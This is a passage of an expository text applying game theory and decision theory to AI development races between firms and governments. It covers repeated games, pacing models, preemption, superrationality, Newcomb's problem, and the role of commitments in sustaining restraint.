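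In a simplified case, Tanya thinks there is a small chance z that Cinque is a reciprocator, who cooperates until someone defects against him and then defects for good, and that otherwise he always defects. With N rounds to play, she could defect throughout, or she could cooperate for as long as he does and defect in the last round. Compared with defecting throughout, the cooperative plan gets her 2(N − 1) more against a reciprocator. Against a constant defector, she gets 1 less in the first round and the same afterwards. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff if z is above 1/(2N − 1), which is about 0.5 per cent with a hundred rounds to go, 2.6 per cent with twenty and 33 per cent with two.

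A selfish Cinque can work this out as well. If he defects early, Tanya learns that he is selfish and he gets 1 a round from then on, so he does better to imitate a reciprocator until the end is near. Both cooperate for most of the game, and cooperation breaks down in the final rounds. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this explanation in an experiment and found that it predicted the players' behavior well.

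A good reputation is valuable only while there are rounds left to use it in. A government might keep its word about AI for years to keep others' trust, then break it when success would mean it no longer needs that trust. Its rivals could infer little about that decision from its earlier record.

### Investment repeats, but arrival does not

Abraham and colleagues let the choice repeat in a second version of their RAND model. In every round, two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace. With probability p, AGI does not arrive that round, both countries collect some interim return on their investment, and they choose again. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives and the game ends with the payoffs A, B and c of the one-shot model, in which x is the slower country's chance of being first.

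They first suppose that each country fixes its pace until AGI arrives. A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c if AGI arrives this round. If it does not, the country gets the interim return from accelerating alone and forgoes the return from mutual restraint. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < the gain from restraint per round,

where the gain is the interim return when both hold back minus the return to a country that accelerates alone. The table uses the earlier numbers, A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, with c = 1 (the prisoner's dilemma) and c = 3 (the stag hunt).

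| Chance that AGI does not arrive this round (p) | Gain needed, c = 1 | Gain needed, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.15 | −0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | −12.6 |

When AGI is far off, a small advantage from restraint is enough to keep two countries out of a prisoner's dilemma. When AGI is 90 per cent likely to arrive this round, the advantage must be 36 times as large. The negative numbers mean that restraint can hold even if accelerating has a higher payoff in the meantime, and this tolerance grows as AGI gets closer. When AGI is close, the countries are playing something close to the one-shot game, and whether this favours restraint depends on which one-shot game it is.

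Restraint probably doesn't bring higher returns in each round, because the country with the better AI usually gains more from it. Suppose the interim returns are 2 each when both hold back, 1 each when both accelerate, and 3 for a country that accelerates alone. With c = 1, no value of p makes restraint an equilibrium if the countries fix their pace in advance. If they can respond to each other, though, a grim trigger can sustain restraint. By the RAND formulas, keeping to restraint is worth 14 against 10.9 for cheating at p = 0.8, and 8 against 7.8 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.1, cheating is worth more, 6.8 against 6.2. Restraint is worth more than cheating when p is above about 0.44.

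In both versions, p doesn't depend on what the countries do. In a real race, a mutual slowdown would delay AGI and add rounds, while a secret sprint would bring AGI closer and leave fewer rounds.

### Keeping pace with safety

In the RAND model, countries choose between two speeds, and the danger depends only on whether anyone hurries. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can choose any speed and change it at any moment. The two economists wrote the paper in September 2026, after Dario Amodei called for developers to "pace the frontier", to study when profit-seeking firms would do so without government intervention.

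Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), and its capability K is the sum of its past speeds. A safety level Z, which represents progress in alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm's K is at or below Z. When it is above Z, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment, and the hazard h is its chance per unit of time. The hazard may rise with the distance above Z, in which case Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would give a race from the safety level the same value. A firm's profit is proportional to e^(αK − βK′), where K′ is the rival's capability and α is larger than β, so each firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, and both gain if they advance together.

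They compare two patterns of play. In one, both firms always race. In the other, which they call pacing, firms move at speed g when they are level with each other and with Z, and a firm that has pulled ahead may wait for its rival to catch up.

| Hazard | Which pattern is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| h below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| h between the two lines | Racing and pacing |
| h above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

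The lower line is the extra profit growth both firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is below this line, both firms prefer racing, so they are in deadlock and an agreement to pace would benefit neither, whatever it did for everyone else. The upper line is the extra growth one firm gets by racing while its rival paces.

Between the lines, the ability to see and respond makes all the difference. Take α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, as in one of the paper's examples, and a constant hazard of 0.75. The lines are then at 0.5 and 1. If each firm had to fix its speed for good without seeing the other's, these would be the payoffs per unit of current profit:

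| One firm's payoff | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| **Race** | 0.44 | 0.36 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. But when the firms can watch each other, if one starts to race, its rival does too, so it gets 0.36 instead of 0.44. That is less than the 0.40 it gets when both pace, so it keeps pacing. Above the upper line, the firms don't need this threat, because racing against a rival that paces is worse than pacing, even if the rival never notices.

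Higher hazard, greater patience and faster progress on safety all favour pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the lines fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.75. But if the risk starts at zero at the safety level and rises gradually, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to full speed.

Slowing down alone does not help a firm whose rival will race regardless. In one case that Fudenberg and Koh work out, a firm with a small lead paces until its rival draws level and then races again. Its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. It can also be too late to start pacing, because existing systems stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. If capabilities are already far enough ahead of safety, firms keep racing even under the pacing strategy.

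### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

So far, the firms have seen each other's progress immediately. But AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible only when the firm deploys it. A firm that races in secret builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

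Below the lower line, pacing fails whatever the lag, and at or above the upper line it always holds. Between the lines, it holds only up to a maximum lag. With the numbers above, their formula puts that maximum at about 0.27 units of time, during which a cheat's profit would rise about 30 per cent above the paced level. An endless lag would give the cheat the full 0.44 and turn the game back into the one-shot dilemma. Firms can therefore gain by showing outsiders their internal progress.

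Being unsure of the rival's character can do as much harm as being unsure of its progress. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model from July, assumes that a firm that stops can never start again and that its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. Each firm also suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops, rather than a sensible one. Suppose the unit of time in the main example is a year, so that a race lasts a year on average before disaster, and that news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive. By the paper's formulas, if each firm thinks the chance that its rival is sensible is below about 9 per cent, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Between 9 and 17 per cent, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Above 17 per cent, two sensible firms have only a small chance of racing for ever, and that chance shrinks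 quickly as trust grows. These thresholds are low because such a dangerous race is worth little to either firm.

Doubt about the other player makes cooperation easier in the 1982 argument, where that player might be a reciprocator, but harder here, where the rival might be a fanatic. Faster news about what a rival has done does not always help either. A firm that expects to hear quickly may prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. At intermediate levels of trust, speeding up the news can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and only speeding it up further restores it.

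### When the race is already in its last round

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the leading firm earns more, but the trailing firm can keep competing until disaster strikes. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), first circulated as *The Suicide Region*, studies the opposite case, in which the first to deploy AGI takes nearly everything. It starts with a race already under way and analyzes when a side will deploy.

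Let M be the cost of the project and s the share of a safe win that goes to the loser. With V, D and q as in the race model, the side that deploys first expects (1 − s)(1 − q)V − qD − M, and the other expects s(1 − q)V − qD. A side prefers to go first if

V > M / ((1 − 2s)(1 − q)).

The loss from catastrophe, qD, has cancelled out because both sides suffer it whoever deploys. But deploying is better than a world without AGI only if

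V > (M + qD) / ((1 − s)(1 − q)).

If V lies between these two values, each side deploys even though it expects a net loss. Tan calls this range the suicide region. With D = 90, q = 20 per cent, M = 1 and s = 0, it runs from 1.25 to 23.75. At V = 10, the side that goes first expects −11 and the side that waits expects −18. Doubling D raises the top of the range to 46.25 and leaves the bottom unchanged, so a worse catastrophe does not deter either side and makes it more likely that they race at an expected loss.

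Tan infers that a "warning shot", a disaster short of extinction, would not slow the race by itself, because it would only raise everyone's estimate of D. It might even speed up the race, because a side that thinks its AI is safer than its rival's has a further reason to go first, worth D times the difference in risk. With D = 90 and risks of 10 and 20 per cent, that is 9, almost as much as the prize.

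Tan's result is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's, in which more danger favours restraint, if danger deters people from entering a race but not from finishing it. D cancels out in Tan's argument because the follower always faces a rival who deploys, just as it cancels out in the race model whenever the rival builds. If the rival would also have waited, waiting would be worth 0 rather than −18, and the size of D would matter a great deal. Tan accepts this in discussing RAND's one-shot model, which describes the moment before a race begins, when each side can still decide whether to run. Once the race is on, Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default. Tan does not prove that real rivals have passed the point of no return, and the argument does not apply to those who have not.

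Tan's treatment of monitoring fits this reading. Early on, a leader could learn from reliable monitoring that its rival is years away, and then take its time over safety. Near the end, a lagging side might learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose everything, and rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan's remedy is to share the prize, but with the numbers above, the loser would have to receive about 49 per cent of a safe win to keep either side from deploying earlier than is best for the two together.

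Even when the game really is repeated, repetition can make the rivalry worse, as it did when Root turned the one-shot game of mutual sabotage into a repeated one. Future rounds can bring threats as well as rewards. If sabotage this year weakens the rival for years to come, a longer horizon makes sabotage more attractive. The folk theorem assumes that every round offers the same game, so it doesn't cover a race in which one round's winner enters the next one stronger.

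### Questions to ask before relying on repetition

Whether the choice is made only once depends first on how long a side would take to notice that its rival was cheating, compared with how long the rival would need to finish. Suppose a secret project has a 20 per cent chance each year of producing the decisive AI. If the other side would discover it after a month, the project has about a 2 per cent chance of finishing undetected. If discovery would take three years, the chance is 49 per cent. A round lasts from the cheating to the response, so if no response comes before the finish, the game is one-shot, however many years it lasts.

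Detecting cheating helps only if the other side can respond in a way that harms the cheater. That depends on whether the side that held back can resume quickly, with its chips and staff still in place. A paused project that can restart in weeks preserves the threat of retaliation, but it also lets its owner cheat faster, so the rival has to watch it more closely.

Whether the choice is made only once depends on what the two sides are choosing. Decisions about research budgets, training runs and chip purchases usually recur, but switching on a system that its builders expect to be able to disarm every rival is a single choice. The same government can be in a repeated game over its budget and a one-shot game over that system, and it would be a mistake to assume that what works in one will work in the other.

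It also helps to check whether both sides benefit from restraint before the race ends. If they gain something every year, such as trade, fewer accidents or access to each other's safety research, each has something to lose by cheating before the end. If the only benefit of a pause is avoiding a catastrophe at the end, neither side has a benefit it can withdraw along the way if the other cheats.

The hardest question is whether both sides agree on how many rounds are left. A laboratory that has just found the last missing step knows that it is in the final round. Its rival does not know this and may still expect the threat of retaliation to keep the laboratory cooperating.

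## Judging whether your choice and your rival's are linked

In the hardest case so far, V is 10, D is 90 and the risk is 5 per cent, so the race between the two builders is a prisoner's dilemma. The decisive AI will arrive before either side can respond to cheating, and the two sides can't talk. By Tanya's reasoning, both should build. Some philosophers and computer scientists think this reasoning ignores the possibility that the two choices are linked, meaning that one is evidence about the other or that the same reasoning determines both. If the two sides think alike, a side that pauses has reason to expect that its rival is pausing too.

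### The argument from similarity

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, compared the dilemma to long division. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both write down 39, although neither influences the other. If reason alone also determines what to do in a prisoner's dilemma, everyone who reasons correctly must make the same choice, so either all such players cooperate and get 3 each, or all of them defect and get 1 each. A player who sees this will cooperate and can expect the others to cooperate for the same reason.

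Hofstadter knew that this sounded like voodoo to many people, and answered with a story about envelopes. Other people's answers to a division problem are sealed in envelopes on your desk. You are about to write 49 as your own answer when you notice a mistake and change it to 39. The answers in the envelopes haven't changed, but you now expect them to be 39. In the same way, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating because of an argument should also revise their opinion about what similar players have already done.

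Hofstadter called such players superrational. His definition requires each player to reason well, to rely on the others to reason well, to rely on them to rely on everyone else, and so on. Two people could be alike in every way and still fail to be superrational together because neither knew they were alike.

Hofstadter also considered whether such players should choose by rolling dice. If both independently cooperate with the same probability p, each has an expected payoff of 1 + 3p − p², which is highest at p = 1, so they should always cooperate. In the race model at a 5 per cent risk, where p is the probability of pausing, the expected payoff is 4.5p² − 4.5. Two builders who each pause with probability one half avoid only a quarter of the expected loss from a mutual race, because a pause helps only if both sides keep it.

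### Twins, boxes and predictors

The argument that your choices are linked is most persuasive when the other player is a copy of you. In one version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, police arrest Twinky and her clone. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. If the players are instead two copies of a computer program that involves no randomness, and both get the same inputs, they will give the same answer, so the outcomes in which only one confesses can't happen. The argument from dominance still applies, however, because whatever the clone does, Twinky serves less time if she confesses.

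The same clash appears in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. A player can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000. But the million is already in the box or it isn't, and either way the player gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking only the opaque one.

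Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two problems are the same. In his version, each of two prisoners can take or leave a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if and only if the other leaves the thousand. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with T = $1,001,000, R = $1,000,000, P = $1,000 and S = $0. Each prisoner also faces a Newcomb problem, except that the million depends on the other's choice rather than a prediction.

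Lewis removed that difference in steps. The prediction needn't come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction, provided the million depends on some process that could be used to make one. The best such process would be to put a replica of the player in a replica of the situation and see what it does. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same position, such as a fellow prisoner. The replica can be a poor one, since with these payoffs it has to match the player's choice only slightly more often than a coin toss would.

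If Lewis is right that the prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem, a person who would take one box should cooperate with a rival who is similar enough, and a person who would take both should defect even against a twin. Lewis would have taken both boxes and defected, however alike the partners were, because his own choice would not affect his partner's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez have argued that the two puzzles differ in important ways.

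### Three decision theories

The disagreement is about how to calculate the value of a move. In causal decision theory, a player compares what each move would cause. A builder who gives the rival a chance u of pausing uses the same u for both moves. In the race model at a 5 per cent risk, pausing is worth −14(1 − u) and building is worth 5u − 4.5(1 − u). Building is better by 9.5 − 4.5u, which is positive for any u from 0 to 1, so a causal reasoner builds even against a twin.

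In evidential decision theory, a player judges each move by what they would expect after learning they had made it, so the chance that the rival pauses differs between the two moves. If the rival's choice matches the player's 95 per cent of the time, the expected value of pausing is 0.05 × −14 = −0.7 and that of building is 0.95 × −4.5 + 0.05 × 5, or about −4, so an evidential reasoner pauses.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a third view, functional decision theory. Under this theory, a player treats the choice as the output of a decision procedure and asks what would happen if that procedure gave each possible answer. Twinky's clone runs the same procedure, so if the answer were to stay silent, both would stay silent. Twinky should therefore stay silent.

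Evidential and functional reasoners can disagree when a choice is correlated with an outcome that does not depend on how the choice is made. In a standard example, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. An evidential reasoner seems to have to give up smoking, because smoking is evidence of the gene. A functional reasoner can smoke, because the gene does not depend on how they decide. The usual evidential reply is that a smoker who has noticed the craving already has this evidence, so the decision to smoke adds nothing to it.

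Builders may also act alike for reasons unrelated to shared reasoning. Suppose a breakthrough alarms two governments and both raise their budgets. Their choices match, but each government already knows about the breakthrough, so its own decision gives it little further evidence about the other's.

### How likely a match has to be

Let m be the chance that the rival makes the same choice as you, and suppose for now that it is the same whichever move you make. Cooperating is then worth mR + (1 − m)S, and defecting is worth mP + (1 − m)T. Cooperating is better when m(R − P) is greater than (1 − m)(T − S), which gives

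m > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

T − S is the difference in payoff between being the only defector and being the only cooperator, and R − P is what each player gains if both cooperate instead of both defecting. A large reward for defecting alone, or a terrible result for cooperating alone, raises the threshold, while a large gain from mutual cooperation lowers it.

| Game | T − S | R − P | Match needed |
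|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's boxes | $1,001,000 | $999,000 | 50.05% |
| Tanya and Cinque (5, 3, 1, 0) | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| RAND race, c = 1 | 3.2 | 1 | 76% |
| Race model, q = 1% | 19.8 | 0.9 | 96% |
| Race model, q = 5% | 19 | 4.5 | 81% |
| Race model, q = 9% | 18.2 | 8.1 | 69% |

In the race model, T − S is 2(1 − q)V and R − P is qD. The match needed falls as the risk rises, from higher values within the prisoner's dilemma to two-thirds at the line where it becomes a stag hunt. Lewis's payoffs make cooperation look easier than it is for builders, because his prisoners risk a thousand dollars for a million. A builder who pauses at a 5 per cent risk gives up far more for a much smaller shared gain.

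It is easy to put the wrong number into the formula, such as how often the two governments' choices match. Suppose each government builds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Their choices match about 90 per cent of the time, which is well above the threshold. But if one pauses, the chance that the other has paused too is only 5 per cent, so pausing is worth −13.3 and building is worth about −4.

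The safe method is to estimate two probabilities: that the rival cooperates if you do, and that it defects if you do. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is better when three times the first plus four times the second exceeds 5. If the probabilities are 90 and 50 per cent, the total is 4.7 and defecting is better. If they are 50 and 90 per cent, the total is 5.1 and cooperating is better.

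### Binmore's objection

The economist Ken Binmore thinks the argument is a mistake, which he calls the fallacy of the twins. In *Game Theory* (2007), he grants that two rational people with the same problem will choose the same move. But he denies that Alice can assume Bob will match her whatever she does, because Bob is rational and will not cooperate when defecting is the dominant move.

He also objects that if the players' choices are linked, they are not choosing independently and so are not playing the prisoner's dilemma. If the two had to make the same choice, there would be only one player, and the reasoning about twins would be what he calls "a correct analysis of the wrong game". He makes the same complaint about voting. Even if ten thousand people think as you do, none of them will stay at home because you did.

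Binmore also rejects Newcomb's problem. He holds that no game can meet all three of its conditions, which are that Alice chooses after Bob has made his prediction, that Bob knows what she will choose, and that she has more than one choice. The story becomes consistent if Bob can be wrong, but Binmore insists that no adjustment of the numbers will make it best to play a dominated move.

His point about independence is partly about terminology. A government that has worked out its payoffs wants to know what to do, whether or not a textbook would rename the game once the two sides turned out to think alike. The right choice depends on whether real rivals choose independently, which the definition of a game can't settle.

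Binmore's other argument is harder to answer. Hofstadter would reply that a player who is still deliberating can't assume that defecting is rational, since that is the point in dispute. Whichever move turns out to be rational will be rational for both players. Binmore would answer that a two-line proof already settles the question by showing that defecting is better whatever the other player does. But that proof includes the case where one player defects and the other cooperates, which can't happen between perfect copies.

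John Leslie (1991) defended cooperating with an exact double by imagining a universe made of two identical halves. If a person in one half throws a stone at a bird, the double in the other half throws one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and thought it as good as real causing for getting things done. Few people who accept that description would defect against their double. The argument weakens as the double becomes less exact, and it gives no reason to cooperate with a stranger who merely went to a similar school.

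Superrationality differs from the moral question "Suppose everybody behaved like that?", which Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, remembers hearing from his mother. A related objection treats the two as the same. But his mother's question applies even if nobody else will behave that way, whereas a superrational player cooperates only because they expect the others to cooperate too.

### Schwarz's objections to functional decision theory

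In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticizes a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares that he had refereed for a journal. In his first example, you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once, and nobody will ever blackmail you again. Functional decision theorists would refuse, because blackmailers are less likely to target people who refuse. Schwarz finds this absurd, since you are already being blackmailed and refusing can't change that.

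In his second case, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, the man would probably never have been born. He is glad to exist, so he has children and is miserable.

Schwarz's most technical objection is that a functional reasoner must imagine a mathematical falsehood to compare the two moves. A decision procedure is a mathematical function with a fixed output. If the function in fact gives "build", the reasoner must imagine that it gives "pause", which is much like imagining that 507 divided by 13 is 40. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so it is unclear what else would be true in the imagined case. Yudkowsky and Soares listed this as the main open question for their theory.

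Schwarz also doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that functional reasoners do better. Which reasoners do better depends on who else is around, since someone might reward causal reasoners and punish functional ones. To design agents that cooperate, Schwarz would rather change what they care about. If Twinky cared about her clone's sentence as much as her own, she would have no reason to confess. But such kindness changes the payoffs, so it doesn't help two governments already in a true prisoner's dilemma.

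These objections weaken functional decision theory more than they weaken the case for cooperating with a twin. An evidential reasoner doesn't have to imagine anything impossible, because a player who hasn't finished the calculation doesn't know its result and can ask what to expect in either case. Schwarz himself suggests that functional decision theory could use an ordinary supposition instead, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses this".

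The blackmail case depends on the victim ignoring something they already know, whereas two builders who choose at the same moment don't yet know each other's choice. If satellites show that the rival has started to build, your own choice is no longer useful evidence about the rival's. Evidential and causal reasoners then agree that building (−4.5) is better than pausing (−14). Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict on blackmail from neutral premises, and the same seems true of the twins.

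### What it takes for two choices to be linked

Buhler, in *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, broke the idea of similarity into parts. A player needs substantial confidence in each of these:

1. The two players use compatible decision theories.
2. They form their beliefs in similar ways.
3. They have seen compatible evidence.
4. A player ought to take a link into account when choosing.

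The choices are linked if the first three conditions hold, and the fourth makes that link a reason to cooperate. Two causal reasoners who are exact copies meet the first three but both defect. A causal reasoner and an evidential reasoner fail the first, because the causal reasoner defects even though the evidential reasoner cooperates. Two evidential reasoners can also fail if only one of them thinks they are linked.

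In the comments on Buhler's post, one reader asked why it should matter how the players formed their beliefs. If Alice and Bob both believe that they think alike, both will cooperate. Buhler replied with the example of a program that always cooperates. Alice may believe that she and the program are linked and cooperate on that basis, but that belief, even if shared, doesn't create a link. If she defected, the program would still cooperate and she would get 5 instead of 3.

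A player usually can't be sure that its choice is linked to its rival's. In *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?*, the appendix to the post, Buhler works out how likely the link must be to justify cooperating. Let a be the chance that the choices are linked, so that the rival is certain to match, and g the chance that an unlinked rival cooperates. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an evidential reasoner should cooperate if a is above (1 + g)/(3 + g), which is one third when g is 0 and one half when g is 1. If g is one half, a must be above 43 per cent, which corresponds to a 71 per cent chance that the two choices match.

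The same method applied to the race model at a 5 per cent risk gives a threshold for a of

(9.5 − 4.5g) / (14 − 4.5g).

Cooperating is rational only if the link is at least 68 per cent likely when an unlinked rival is sure to build, or 62 per cent likely when an unlinked rival is as likely to pause as to build. Doubts about evidential reasoning raise the required likelihood. Suppose a leader is 75 per cent confident that linked choices are a reason to cooperate, weighs the two theories by their expected payoffs, and takes g to be one half. The chance of a link times that confidence must then be above 62 per cent, so a link that is 80 per cent likely falls just short (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6).

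### When the players can see how alike they are

Hofstadter told his players that they were all about equally bright, and Lewis left his prisoners to judge for themselves how alike they were. Neither gave the players a measure of their similarity. Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) add one in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*. Each player submits a policy to play on its behalf, and each policy sees only a single number, a credible but slightly noisy measure of how different the two policies are. This requires much less than AIs that can read each other's code.

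In their main example, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and each player's policy is a threshold. The policy sees a difference, equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, and cooperates only if that difference is no greater than its own threshold. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate and get 3 each. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.8, it cooperates only 60 per cent of the time, but the gap also causes the other player to cooperate only 80 per cent of the time. The player who lowered its threshold then expects 2.8, less than the 3 it would get with a threshold of 1.

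Mutual cooperation is therefore an ordinary equilibrium here, and even a causal reasoner should accept it, because a player's policy now affects the input to the other player's policy. Binmore could agree, since the players are playing a different game. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that a version of the folk theorem for repeated games holds here, given a suitable measure of difference between policies.

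The race is a harder case. With the same kind of signal and the race model's payoffs at a 5 per cent risk, a side that cuts its threshold from 1 to 0.5 always builds, while its rival pauses half the time. This deviation is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × −4.5 = 0.25, slightly more than the 0 from a mutual pause, so the pause collapses. At a 6 per cent risk, the same deviation is worth −0.7 and the pause holds. A sharper signal would also sustain the pause at lower risks.

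Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether machine-learning systems find these equilibria. When two randomly initialised policies took turns learning the best response to each other, they generally ended up in mutual defection. Policies that first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents reached partly cooperative equilibria instead.

### Are rival leaders alike enough?

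Hofstadter thought that the United States and the Soviet Union were almost interchangeable, but that their citizens didn't see it. His definition of superrationality requires players to know that they reason alike, so this similarity wasn't enough to link the two countries' choices. Two leaders who reason alike without knowing it have no reason to expect each other to make the same choice.

Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, accepts the argument for superrationality but thinks it has little practical importance between people on Earth. One reason is that we usually know a good deal about the other party. A government can use diplomats, satellites and decades of experience to predict what its rival will do, and its own decision adds little evidence. The link is strongest when a player knows almost nothing else about the other.

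The number of players also matters, and in a race, each additional rival makes a pause less likely to hold. In one of Oesterheld's examples, each of 20 people can either add $2 to everyone else's payment or take $5. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if one person's choice to cooperate raises each of the other 19 people's chance of cooperating by more than about 13 percentage points, because the 19 small effects add up. In a race, a pause fails if even one company refuses to join. A company with four rivals, each 95 per cent likely to match it independently of the others, has only an 81 per cent chance that all four will pause when it does.

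Heads of AI companies are probably more alike than heads of government, since many of them have read the same arguments and hired from the same laboratories. But leaders who reason alike can still choose differently if their estimates differ. Suppose two leaders follow the evidential rule and each sees an 85 per cent chance that their choices will match. One puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent, needs at least an 81 per cent chance of a match to justify pausing, and so pauses. The other puts the risk at 2 per cent, needs 92 per cent, and builds, so the first leader pauses alone even though neither has miscalculated.

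A leader persuaded by these arguments should also ask whether the rival has heard them. If the rival's advisers think only in terms of dominance, the fact that the leader was persuaded is evidence that the two sides reason differently. Public claims to think alike are weak evidence, because each side in a prisoner's dilemma wants the other to cooperate, whatever it plans to do itself.

Better evidence would come from decisions that each side made before it knew the other's, since two sides that copy or respond to each other will also match. Among these decisions, one should count how often the rival held back when one's own side did. Records of how the rival reached its decisions would also help. If its officials argued in a memo that they had to build because the other side would build anyway, that government will build however similar its opponent is. War games could supply more cases if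 players with experience of each government chose separately and recorded their reasons, although a player who risks nothing may choose differently from a president.

Two governments would come closest to the twin case if each put the question to a copy of the same AI model and followed its answer. The match could be almost perfect if both copies received the same facts and instructions. But each government would write its own briefing and could give its copy a different account of the stakes.

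## Committing in advance, and building an AI that keeps the commitment

Two sides that do not reason alike may still avoid a mutual race if one of them can bind itself before either moves. A commitment removes some of a player's own options, and Schelling, the nuclear strategist, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that this is often a strength. In one example, a kidnapper loses his nerve and would like to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise to stay silent, but the kidnapper cannot trust the promise because the victim will have no reason to keep it once he is free. Schelling suggested that the victim could confess to a crime, or commit one on the spot, so that the kidnapper could expose him if he talked. The victim would then have a reason to stay silent, and the kidnapper might let him go.

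### What a promise changes

Suppose that in the race model, with V = 10 and D = 90, your side can make a binding promise before anyone moves, and the rival sees and believes it. The table gives the rival's best reply and your payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma at a 5 per cent risk and a stag hunt at 20 per cent.

| What your side promises | Risk of 5 per cent | Risk of 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
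| Nothing | Rival builds, you get −4.5 | Rival may pause or build, you get 0 or −18 |
| To pause, whatever the rival does | Rival builds, you get −14 | Rival pauses, you get 0 |
| To pause if, and only if, the rival pauses | Rival pauses, you get 0 | Rival pauses, you get 0 |

An unconditional promise to pause leaves the rival choosing between R and T. In the prisoner's dilemma T is larger, so the rival builds and you end up 9.5 worse off than if you had promised nothing. In the stag hunt R is larger, so your promise is enough to make the rival pause too.

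Under a conditional promise, a rival who builds gets P instead of T. The rival then chooses between R and P, and R is larger in both games. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) also states that a conditional commitment, unlike an unconditional one, is enough to overcome the prisoner's dilemma.

A promise works only if the rival can see it. Otherwise the rival will do what it would have done anyway, which is to build when the risk is 5 per cent. A secret promise to pause whatever happens then lowers your payoff by 9.5, and a secret conditional promise changes nothing.

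Your side must also learn what the rival has done in time to respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart and who each need the other's help with the harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens second would have to help first, but he knows that his neighbour, once helped, will do better by staying at home the next day. He therefore does not help, and both lose their harvests. Taking turns does not remove the dilemma. But if the neighbour could bind himself to help if, and only if, he had been helped, the other farmer would help him and both would save their harvests. In a stag hunt, taking turns is enough without any promise, because the player who moves second gains by matching a cooperative first move.

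One side acting alone will find it hard to bind itself to such a precise pattern of behaviour, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* suggests that most conditional commitments in society need the consent of several parties. One exception is a plan under which American states each commit to give all their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. However, signing a commitment does not make it binding. The race model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) includes developers who agree to be safe and then cut corners, and others who will accept a loss to punish them.

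Two conditional promises can also fail to settle the outcome. If each side promises to pause if and only if the other does, both keep their promises whether both pause or both build. The game theorist Nigel Howard avoided this by letting one player respond to the other's conditional strategy. The first player copies the second's move, and the second cooperates only with a copier, so both cooperate. The encyclopedia's objections are that nothing determines which player takes which role, and that it is unclear why anyone should expect a player to carry out a stated intention when ignoring it brings a higher payoff.

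### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

A side with no way to bind itself can try to become known as a player that cooperates with cooperators. The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this idea. In about 1965, his colleague Howard Sobel heard him read a paper on self-interest and morality, sketched a payoff matrix, and told him that he was talking about the prisoner's dilemma. Two years later, Gauthier wrote that self-interest could never justify accepting a real disadvantage.

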